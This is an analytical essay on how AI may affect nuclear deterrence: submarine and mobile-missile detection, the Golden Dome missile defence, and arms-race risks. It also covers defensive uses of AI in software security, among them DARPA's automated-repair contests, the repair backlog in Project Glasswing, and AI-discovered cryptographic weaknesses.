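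That result depended heavily on Russian neglect, and Russia has since built new submarines and mobile missiles. Lieber and Press made a more general case in 2017, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. Governments protect nuclear weapons from attack by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. Accurate missiles make hardening less useful, better sensors make weapons harder to hide, and arms reductions have left fewer weapons to spare.

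They estimate that one American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. In the formula that analysts use for silos, this means that the ratio of the warhead's lethal radius to its typical miss distance rose from about 0.37 to 1.8. A defender would need a silo about 120 times as strong to restore the 1985 odds.

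If an attacker sends one such warhead to each of 200 silos and none malfunctions, an average of 20 missiles survive. If it sends two to each, an average of two survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 per cent. Whether accuracy has made disarming strikes possible therefore depends partly on whether a government would attack if it expected one or two missiles in reply.

Lieber and Press thought further arms reductions could be dangerous because they leave an attacker fewer targets while the sensors and non-nuclear weapons that threaten those targets keep improving. They still expected the most powerful countries to be able to protect their forces, but expected those with smaller arsenals to struggle.

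### Submarines

This argument is hardest to make for submarines. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines were in danger. Lieber and Press had pointed to the Cold War, when the US Navy at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. But Soviet submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. American submarines were quieter and sailed straight into the open ocean.

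More recent fears concern "transparent oceans", in which new sensors and computers would make submarines visible everywhere. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies most prominent in this debate: quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar signals can improve detection. He called the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thought it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines would appear in the coming decades.

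Passive sonar listens for a submarine without sending out a pulse. AI can help separate the faint, regular sounds of machinery from the noise of waves, animals and merchant ships. Suppose better software lets an underwater microphone detect a sound a quarter as strong as before. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so the microphone's range doubles, say from 5 km to 10 km. Covering a million square kilometres of sea then takes about 3,200 microphones instead of 12,700.

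That gain would be useful to a navy, but cutting a submarine's noise to a quarter would cancel it. The searching navy would also have to put thousands of microphones in waters where the other side can remove them. Software cannot recover a sound that left no trace in the recording.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made a similar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, the oceans are becoming noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Navies can also send out decoys that play recordings of submarines. Russia and China keep their submarines close to home, where underwater sensors can help protect them.

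Pimpale (2026) takes the opposing view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He expects a country with a large lead in AI to cheaply build enough radar and laser satellites to search whole oceans. The radar would look for the slight wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale concedes that the radar works only in certain conditions, that the lasers need clear weather, and that only underwater drones could follow a submarine continuously.

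Sanchez considered space-based sensors and found no real gain from them, so the two disagree about physics as well as cost. His argument is stronger, because more satellites would give more chances to see a wake, but a slow submarine at depth does not leave a visible one. Sanchez's forecast for "the coming decades" is less certain, since nobody can rule out an unforeseen method of detection.

### Mobile missiles

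Russia and China also keep missiles on large lorries, which stay hidden most of the time and move often. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that the same search would be easier today because of drones, ground sensors, faster data processing and radar satellites that work through cloud and at night.

AI probably helps more with finding launchers on land than with finding submarines. The United States already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and Russia and China display their launchers at parades, so there are many photographs of them. Winter-Levy said that software trained on such material could reduce both the area an attacker has to search and the area it has to bomb by orders of magnitude.

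More frequent satellite coverage greatly shrinks the area in which a mobile launcher could be. An hour after a satellite sees a launcher that drives at 40 km an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres. If satellites pass every six minutes, the area never exceeds about 50 square kilometres. But the launcher can keep driving while the attacker's missile is in flight. In 20 minutes it can go 13 km, which expands the area to about 560 square kilometres, though roads and terrain rule out much of it.

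An attacker also has to know which lorries carry missiles. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 100,000 other lorries of about the same size, and a program correctly identifies 95 per cent of the launchers but misidentifies 1 per cent of the other lorries as launchers. It will flag 95 launchers and 1,000 ordinary lorries as launchers. It has about a 0.6 per cent chance of finding all 100 launchers. A program that identifies 99.9 per cent of launchers still has about a one in ten chance of missing at least one.

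The country that owns the launchers can make these numbers worse for the attacker. Lalwani listed nets over roads, bridges, tunnels, short moves at night, and decoy vehicles that look and behave like launchers. Most of these measures are cheap, and none requires AI as good as the attacker's. She also cited Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, who has argued that AI could help plan deceptions as well as see through them. In a crisis, the defender might attack the satellites, but its opponent could easily interpret that as the first move in a war.

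Mobile missiles may still be vulnerable. Their owner cannot know how good the other side's software has become at finding them, because spy satellites cannot see software improvements. A country that relies on 100 launchers might lose most of them before realising it needed more decoys.

### Silos and parked bombers

Concealment does not protect missile silos. In 2021, independent researchers used commercial satellite images to find three fields in the deserts of northern and western China with a total of about 300 new silos. China previously had about 20. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected the number of Chinese warheads that could reach their targets to double from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and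 cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

Silos are useful in large numbers even if one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of them. Sending two warheads to each of 300 silos takes 600, or almost two-fifths of the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed the United States to deploy until it expired in February 2026. China does not have to fill every silo, since an attacker who cannot tell full silos from empty ones must aim at all of them, as with the MX shelters. If all 300 were loaded, three missiles would survive on average, even if no American warhead malfunctioned.

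Missiles in silos can also be launched before an incoming attack arrives. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards this practice, known as launch on warning, with new satellites and radars to support it. The Chinese government has said little about the purpose of the silos. If the Pentagon is right, the silos protect China's missiles partly by allowing a quick launch, and China now faces the problem of false alarms that American and Soviet officers faced for decades.

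Small drones can destroy long-range bombers that have no protection. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones, 117 of them by its own account. Its security service had hidden the drones in wooden cabins, and lorry drivers who apparently knew nothing of the plan took the cabins to places near the runways. One base was in eastern Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The Ukrainian government said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about 10 of those destroyed. Many of the aircraft hit were long-range bombers of types that Russia no longer makes.

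RAND's analysts would have recognised the bombers' vulnerability, although the drones would have been new to them. The drones took off so close to the bases that radar on the border was useless and crews on alert would hardly have had time to reach their aircraft. Closed hangars would have saved many of the bombers, and strong netting might have saved some. AI played a small part at most. People steered the drones over Russian mobile-phone networks, though the security service said that software could take over if the signal failed.

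The attack shows that a country without nuclear weapons can destroy exposed aircraft cheaply. It is weaker evidence about first strikes, because Ukraine wanted to stop the bombers from launching conventional missiles at its cities, and Russia's silos and submarines were untouched. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A similar attack in a crisis between two nuclear states might end very differently, because each would be wondering whether missiles would follow.

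### Golden Dome

A missile that survives a first strike still has to get past the attacker's defences. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and has kept a small force of interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to defend against North Korea. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger system, soon renamed Golden Dome, to defend the country against every kind of missile from any enemy. The plan included interceptors in orbit.

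The plan has since become more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, announced in September 2026 that its first priorities are defending against a surprise attack on American leaders and an attack by a "rogue nation". The Pentagon intends to complete this stage by 2028, mainly by connecting existing equipment, and a second stage with newer technology by 2035. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for the space interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027.

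Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly able to do what Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures probably describe different systems, but the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on its design, so outsiders can't tell how much they differ. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), Senate appropriators pointed to the gap in November and asked for an independent estimate. They also objected that the Pentagon wanted $17.1 billion of next year's money to come from a one-off bill and only $398 million from the regular budget.

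Interceptors in orbit are the most expensive part of Golden Dome. As under SDI, they would have to hit a missile while its engines are still burning. But they circle the Earth constantly, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch site. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many are needed to keep enough within reach. They calculate an interceptor's reach by multiplying its speed by the time it has to fly, which is the missile's burn time minus the time needed to detect the launch and release the interceptor.

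For example, a Russian Topol missile burns for about 180 seconds. An interceptor that leaves its satellite after 45 seconds and flies at 4 km a second can reach a target 540 km away. A circle of that size covers about one part in 560 of the Earth's surface. If the satellites are spread evenly, it therefore takes about 560 to keep one within reach. The same simplified calculation gives these numbers for other missiles:

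| Missile | Burn time | Satellites per missile, release after 45 s | Satellites per missile, release after 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18, an older liquid-fuel type | about 250 s | 240 | 180 |
| Topol, solid fuel | about 180 s | 560 | 370 |
| Hypothetical fast-burning type | 100 s | 3,400 | 1,400 |

Orbits that avoid the far north and south would reduce these numbers somewhat, but interceptors that miss or take time to reach full speed would increase them. Releasing an interceptor after 15 seconds leaves a person almost no time to decide, and Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch.

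According to CBO figures in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, this part of the system would have 7,800 interceptors in orbit and could engage ten missiles at once. Each satellite would last about five years, so the United States would have to launch about 30,000 over 20 years, at a cost of $743 billion. Stein and colleagues estimate that several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors would be needed, depending on the threat. Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, reports an American Enterprise Institute scenario with as many as 85,400 interceptors and an American Physical Society estimate of at least 1,600 for each modern solid-fuel missile.

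The space interceptors fall far short of Nitze's 1985 cost test. CBO's figures imply a cost of about $74 billion for each missile that the interceptors can engage. If a new missile and its silo cost an enemy $200 million, the defence is about 370 times as expensive. Mass production would lower the cost of the defence, but it would need to fall very far to pass the test. Guetlein has told Congress that the Pentagon will not produce the space interceptors if it cannot do so affordably. Defense One (2026) reports that CBO's estimate drops to $448 billion without them.

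Supporters think the technology has changed enough to justify another attempt. The Atlantic Council published a case for Golden Dome on the grounds that cheaper launches, better sensors and AI have made a layered defence achievable today, and that North Korea or Iran might not be deterrable in the usual way. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future, and are doubtful about stopping smaller ones. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles at once, and a single Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads.

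Lamb and Grego list "a ragged retaliation", or whatever a country can still fire after a first strike, among the smaller attacks that some experts want to defend against. A limited defence can therefore worry a large nuclear power, as city defences did in the 1960s. A system that can engage ten missiles at once might stop all five that survived from a force of 100, but not the 20 that survived from a force of 400. This gives a government that fears both accurate missiles and Golden Dome a reason to build more missiles, even though Golden Dome could never stop a full attack.

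Russia and China objected in these terms in a joint statement in May 2025, calling Golden Dome deeply destabilising. Russia had already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile to avoid American defences. President Vladimir Putin presented them in 2018 as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and Russia announced successful tests of both in October 2025. China tested a glider in 2021 that travelled partly around the world before descending. CBO expects that either country could overwhelm the agency's hypothetical system with existing missiles, but might build more to be sure. Some of China's nuclear expansion began before Golden Dome, so the project cannot have caused that part, though older American defences may have contributed to it.

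### Would a large lead in AI end deterrence?

Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways AI might let a country escape retaliation. The country could use AI to find and destroy all of a rival's weapons, disable the networks through which the rival's leaders order a launch, or shoot down whatever the rival fires. They expect all three to remain too difficult. The attacker has to succeed against silos, submarines and mobile missiles almost simultaneously, without a rehearsal, while the other side adapts. Deep bunkers and submarine captains with sealed orders make it hard for an attack on communications alone to prevent retaliation.

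Politics also discourages a first strike. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, and then risk American cities by attacking. The decision would probably be harder if the system's reasoning were too complicated for the president's advisers to check.

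Pimpale thinks most of these obstacles are financial. He expects AI to cut the cost of designing and making military equipment by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then build satellites, interceptors and accurate missiles in quantities that no country can afford today, while its rival still paid the old prices. Small, accurate warheads might reduce deaths from a first strike to tens of thousands, a number he thinks leaders might accept.

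Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller saving. In the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, he found that research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. He thinks AI could largely take over this work. If it did all of it for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of building and launching the rockets, including welding, materials and purchased parts. Pimpale argues that many parts are expensive mainly because of the design and testing behind them. This is plausible, but it means the forecast depends on savings throughout a long chain of suppliers.

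Even a tenfold cut in the cost of interceptors might not be enough. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the two equally expensive. On CBO's figures for space interceptors, the defence would still cost about 37 times as much as the missiles after a tenfold cut.

The rival would also have to stay far behind for years. If it acquired similar AI two years later, its own missiles and decoys would become cheaper then too. Satellites and interceptors on the scale Pimpale describes would take several years to launch, and everyone could see the launches.

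Lalwani and Winter-Levy's argument is weaker in that they mostly ask whether a country could carry out a "splendid" first strike, one that destroys everything. Partial success also matters in Ellsberg's formula. If AI helps an attacker destroy more of its rival's mobile missiles, so that its expected loss from striking first falls from 90 to 60 while its loss from being struck first stays at 100, the threshold for striking drops from 0.9 to 0.6. This makes a severe crisis more dangerous even though neither side can disarm the other.

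Specialists disagree about how much an arsenal's vulnerability weakens deterrence. Many academics hold that nuclear war would be unacceptable whether 10 per cent of the enemy's weapons survived or half. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* attributes to the optimists the view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. American policy has long treated limiting damage as worthwhile, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The academics are probably right about a government that is free to keep the peace, but American war planners were thinking of one that believed the peace was already over.

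On balance, Lalwani and Winter-Levy have the stronger case about the mid-2030s, mainly because of submarines. As long as a few remain hidden, destroying silos and mobile missiles cannot prevent retaliation, and Sanchez found only gradual improvement in the means of detecting submarines. This conclusion is more certain for the United States and Russia than for a country such as North Korea, which has few weapons and no comparable submarine force.

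Both sides of the dispute agree that speed matters. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI produces military advantages with how fast other countries adapt to them. If a country adapts too slowly, it may be exposed for a year or two, even though it could have protected itself with more time. He thinks this is most likely to result from software that analyses data the United States already collects, because rivals might not know that anything had changed. That danger applies mainly to mobile missiles. Searching the oceans or building a missile shield would take a lot of new equipment, giving other countries time to respond.

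### Arming against a breakthrough that may never come

Governments cannot wait to see who is right, because a new class of missile submarine takes well over a decade to design and build. A navy that starts after a breakthrough will be exposed for years. Suppose the harm from being caught without extra protection would be 50 times the price of that protection. Building it is then worthwhile if the government puts the chance of being caught above 2 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 5 per cent would build it, even though there is a 95 per cent chance that the danger never appears.

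A rival that sees the new weapons but doesn't know the reasons for them may conclude that the other country is preparing to attack. It may then add weapons of its own, as the United States did when it misread the Tallinn system. Fear of AI may be harder to dispel, because photographs can't prove that a rival lacks better software for finding missile-carrying lorries.

How much harm this does depends on how a frightened government responds. Quieter submarines, decoys and tunnels do not threaten other countries' weapons, but they are slow to build, and some are expensive. A government can change its orders more quickly. Within weeks, it can adopt a policy of launching on warning, keep more missiles ready to fire, or let junior officers launch if they lose contact with the capital.

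Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think the approach of artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) could push governments towards riskier ways of preserving their nuclear deterrents. A country that feared an AI-assisted attack on its leaders might authorise more people to launch. More countries might build "dead hand" systems, which fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. A weaker state could threaten to explode a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory and damage the climate for everyone, which no missile defence could prevent. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because each makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

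A risky alert posture can easily be more dangerous than the threat it is meant to guard against. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance over the next 20 years that a rival becomes able to disarm a country, and one chance in 20 that it would then attack. The risk of attack is 0.25 per cent. If launching on warning adds a 0.2 per cent chance of accidental war each year, it adds about 4 per cent over the same 20 years, or 16 times as much. These numbers are invented, and a government that trusted its rival less would put the risk of attack higher. But a risky alert posture adds danger every year, whether or not the rival ever becomes able to disarm the country, and a leader who adopts it in a hurry is unlikely to have compared the two risks.

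Pimpale also expects governments to react before the technology arrives, by building larger arsenals, shortening decision times, relying more on launch on warning and trying to interfere with each other's satellites. This warning is more convincing than his forecast of what AI will make possible, because it requires only that governments believe the forecast might be true.

Lieber and Press argued instead in their Belfer Center brief that the United States will keep improving its sensors and precision weapons for conventional war in any case, and that the same equipment threatens nuclear forces. They therefore thought an arms race was nearly inevitable and restraint would gain little. This is a fair point about sensors, which armies want for many purposes, but it is less persuasive for weapons with fewer other uses, such as large numbers of interceptors in orbit or extra warheads for attacking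 silos. A government could limit those without weakening its conventional forces.

Lalwani recommends that governments review their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI might exploit, especially in software, and bring AI and nuclear specialists together before a crisis. She also wants officials to be careful about describing advanced AI as a wonder weapon that they are racing to build. Planners in Beijing or Moscow who took such talk literally would have to start building more missiles now, years before anyone could know whether the weapon would work.

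## AI as a defender of software, command systems and borders, 2016–2026

An AI system that can find weaknesses in a nuclear command network for an attacker can also find them for the network's owner to repair. Some writers want governments and companies to develop this kind of protective technology before more dangerous technology arrives. Silos and submarines discouraged a first strike because they protected the ability to retaliate, and Jervis added that a rival must be able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Software, command networks and drones also raise the questions of whether a protective tool preserves the ability to respond and whether rivals can recognize it as defensive, as well as whether it helps attackers.

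### Building protection first

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives an early example from China's Warring States period. The Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi, helped cities under attack and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical. Their collected writings tell how Mo Zi walked for ten days to dissuade the king of Chu from attacking the state of Song with new siege ladders. He laid out his belt as a city wall and repelled nine simulated attacks by the ladders' designer. He then told the king that 300 of his followers were already on Song's walls with his equipment, and the king gave up the plan. The story may be a legend, but the defences in it protected the city, the king knew about them, and Song could not have used them to attack Chu.

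The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "differential technological development" in 2002 and returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He reasoned that if research continues, people will eventually invent most of what can be invented. A government can seldom prevent a dangerous invention permanently, but it may be able to influence which inventions come first. For example, a vaccine against an engineered virus saves far more lives if it is ready before the virus.

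In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues advise research funders and regulators to favor technologies that make a risky product safer, protect people from its effects, or replace it with a less risky substitute, as low-emission energy does for coal. A funder can speed up these technologies without other countries' agreement, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology usually requires rivals to cooperate.

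Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more political version in 2023 in reply to writers who wanted all technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) calls it "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", or defensive accelerationism for short. He argues that communities can govern themselves more freely where defence is easy, as the Swiss have done behind their mountains, and that nobody then has to decide who the good people are and arm them. He therefore prefers protection that anyone can own, such as secure open-source software or air filters, to protection that one government controls. He is less confident that this would be enough if superintelligent AI arrived within a few years, and for that case he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by at least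 90 per cent for a year or two.

Critics object that most tools help both attackers and defenders. Research on how viruses enter cells helps vaccine makers but could also help someone design a weapon. Supporters can reply that some tools favour defenders more than others. An air filter, for example, protects against an engineered virus but is useless for making one. It is harder for supporters to answer the objection that some tools help defenders only until attackers get them. A company that builds a more capable AI model for defence also means attackers will have one sooner.

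### Machines that find and repair flaws

AI has so far done more defensive work in software than in any other area. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had seven computers compete in a hacking contest in Las Vegas for almost ten hours without human help. According to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), each had to repair flaws in unfamiliar programs within seconds, which usually took people months, while looking for its opponents' weaknesses. A flaw called Heartbleed had exposed about half a million secure web servers for nearly two and a half years before anyone reported it in 2014. DARPA's programme manager hoped the contest would speed the end of attackers' inherent advantage, but the winning machine, Mayhem, had searched for flaws to attack as well as defend. It then came last in a contest against human hackers.

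DARPA's next contest, which ended in August 2025, rewarded only discovery and repair. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair, or "patch", and spent about $152 per task.

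Most of these systems combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique in which a program feeds software millions of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Language models wrote scripts that produced more promising inputs, or read the code to target suspicious places. Other models then analyzed the crash and wrote a patch. The system rebuilt the software to check that the crash no longer happened and that the usual tests still passed.

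Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that a fuzzer alone could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws in good laboratory conditions, which means many were not very hard to find. The winning system scored almost 80 per cent more than the next, mainly because it kept running after close competitors had broken down. Zhang and colleagues also gave two AI coding agents proof of each flaw and asked them for patches. The AI cost about $340. Because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, the patches also had to be checked by hand, which took two person-weeks.

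Formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires for every input, whereas tests cover only the inputs someone has tried. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The code was about 8,700 lines long, and the project took some 20 person-years. DARPA later paid to put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. It gave hackers access to one part of the aircraft's computer, but they could not reach the flight controls.

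AI can now write much of such a proof, and a small program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. The proof does not cover faulty hardware, a badly written specification or a user who gives away a password. Of the software tools described here, verification still helps attackers least, because they can use a list of flaws as easily as the owner can but gain nothing from a proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw.

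### Project Glasswing and the repair problem

By early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but on 7 April gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme, describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic acknowledged that the abilities that make such a model useful for repairing software also make it dangerous if attackers obtain it. The project depended on defenders having the model for some time before attackers had anything as good.

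A month later, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla alone had repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Work on open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects itself, many of them run by volunteers. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. By October its models had flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

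Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's public register of 2 November:

| Findings in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public register | 7,349 |
| Listed: reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
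| Listed: marked fixed | 217 |
| Listed: not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Listed: duplicates | 1,654 |
| Listed: withdrawn | 419 |

Since early September the total had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number marked fixed by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Many findings were also less serious than they first seemed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 reports described no vulnerability. In an earlier count, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way.

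The figure of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the register leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. But an undercount does not explain why findings grew so much faster than repairs. Companies that own their code do better at repairs, and some used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. AI therefore helps defenders most where one organisation can check a patch and send it to every user, and least where volunteers do the checking or nobody updates the equipment.

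Partial repair protects software less than partial hardening protects missiles. If a country hardens half of its silos, it can still retaliate with the missiles in them. If a program has 100 flaws, each with a 20 per cent chance of being found by an attacker, and its owner repairs 90, the attacker still has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of the other ten. If the owner repairs 99, the chance falls to 20 per cent, so most of the protection comes from the last few repairs.

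Patches can also help attackers. In 2008 David Brumley, who later led the team behind Mayhem, and three colleagues showed that a computer could compare a program before and after an update, locate the flaw and work out how to exploit it, often within minutes. Releasing an update can therefore put users who have not yet installed it in more danger. Experts at a July 2025 meeting, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), expected AI to let defenders fix flaws too quickly for attackers to keep up, and attackers to turn to deceiving people instead. They also warned that regulation and overworked staff would slow the defenders. The Glasswing figures support the warning better than the forecast, at least for open-source software.

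A rival can see some of this work and benefit from it. A repair to Linux protects computers in Moscow and Beijing as well as in Washington, and a government that reports a flaw gives up the chance to use it. But outsiders cannot count the flaws a government keeps secret. Anthropic also said in its launch announcement that the United States and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI, a statement that Chinese officials are unlikely to have read as purely defensive.

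### A weakness in the mathematics

Some flaws are in the mathematics a program relies on, so correcting a line of code does not remove them. Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, or check who sent a message. It is safe only while nobody can quickly solve certain problems, such as factoring a very large number.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, uses code-breaking to show how AI changes the economics of research. A team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars to produce one long-shot idea for factoring large numbers. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. At those prices, an AI attempt is worth making even if it is three million times less likely to succeed.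 The approach works for problems whose answers are easy to check, and any government with enough computers could use it equally well.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed. The companies told the US government but did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

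American agencies had already warned about the discoveries on 2 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while the NSA and two other agencies said in a statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments can be true, because a weakness known only to two companies and one government does little harm until someone else finds it.

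The remedy is to replace the old cryptography with "post-quantum" standards, which the US government published in 2024 to resist future quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics, and the newly discovered weaknesses do not affect them. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, had already put the problem of timing into a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years that a message must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the old system, and z the years until an enemy can break it. Messages are at risk if

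x + y > z.

An enemy can record messages now and read them later. If diplomatic messages must stay secret for ten years and replacing the old system takes four, that system has to hold for 14 years from now. A military order mainly needs to be impossible to forge on the day it is sent, so the required secrecy period is zero, and the danger begins only if replacement takes longer than the enemy's search for a way to break the old system.

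Governments have had decades to prepare for quantum computers, which are large and hard to build. An AI system can suddenly shorten the time until current encryption can be broken, and only its owner will know. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the replacement of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. A power company with thousands of old devices in the field will probably take much longer.

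Until then, the discovery helps attackers at least as much as defenders. The companies' announcement gave everyone a reason to hurry, but it also showed foreign laboratories that the search was worth making. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a strong argument for continuing the research, but a weaker one for keeping secret what the United States will do with the results. Chinese and Russian officials now know that Washington has learned of weaknesses in codes that their own ministries may use, and they cannot tell whether American spies are exploiting them. An intelligence agency exploiting such weaknesses has a reason to act before the other side replaces its systems. The new standards are at least public, so any country can adopt them.

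### Protecting the power to give the order

Outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect any nuclear command system. Many military links use secret keys shared in advance, and these are probably safer. But leaders could still fear losing the power to respond, because an intruder might blind the warning sensors, feed them false data, cut the links to the forces or corrupt the codes crews use to recognise a valid order.

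In October 2010 launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour because of a badly fitted circuit card. The US Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles by other means. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later wrote that the incident led investigators to look for ways hackers could cause the same fault. He also described an older case in which the Pentagon discovered that outsiders might be able to gain access to a radio station in Maine that sends orders to submarines. The navy changed its procedures so that crews would check an unexpected launch order. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that, over the previous five years, testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined.

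Spying can look like preparation for an attack. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2018 that American warning satellites and communications serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An intruder who only wants to monitor a conventional war may therefore enter a nuclear command system, and the owner cannot easily tell whether the intruder's software is meant to spy or to destroy. A frightened government might then loosen its control of nuclear weapons, as several teams did in the cyber war game.

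Extra routes for sending an order, which researchers recommended after that game, help most if they do not all fail for the same reason. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of blocking each of three independent routes, it has a 2.7 per cent chance of blocking them all. But if all three run the same program with the same flaw, the chance of blocking them all is still 30 per cent. AI makes such a shared flaw easier to find, so using different equipment on each route is more useful than before. Formal verification suits the small programs that check codes and pass on orders. Britain also keeps a handwritten letter from the prime minister in a safe on each submarine, beyond the reach of hackers, to be opened if the government no longer exists.

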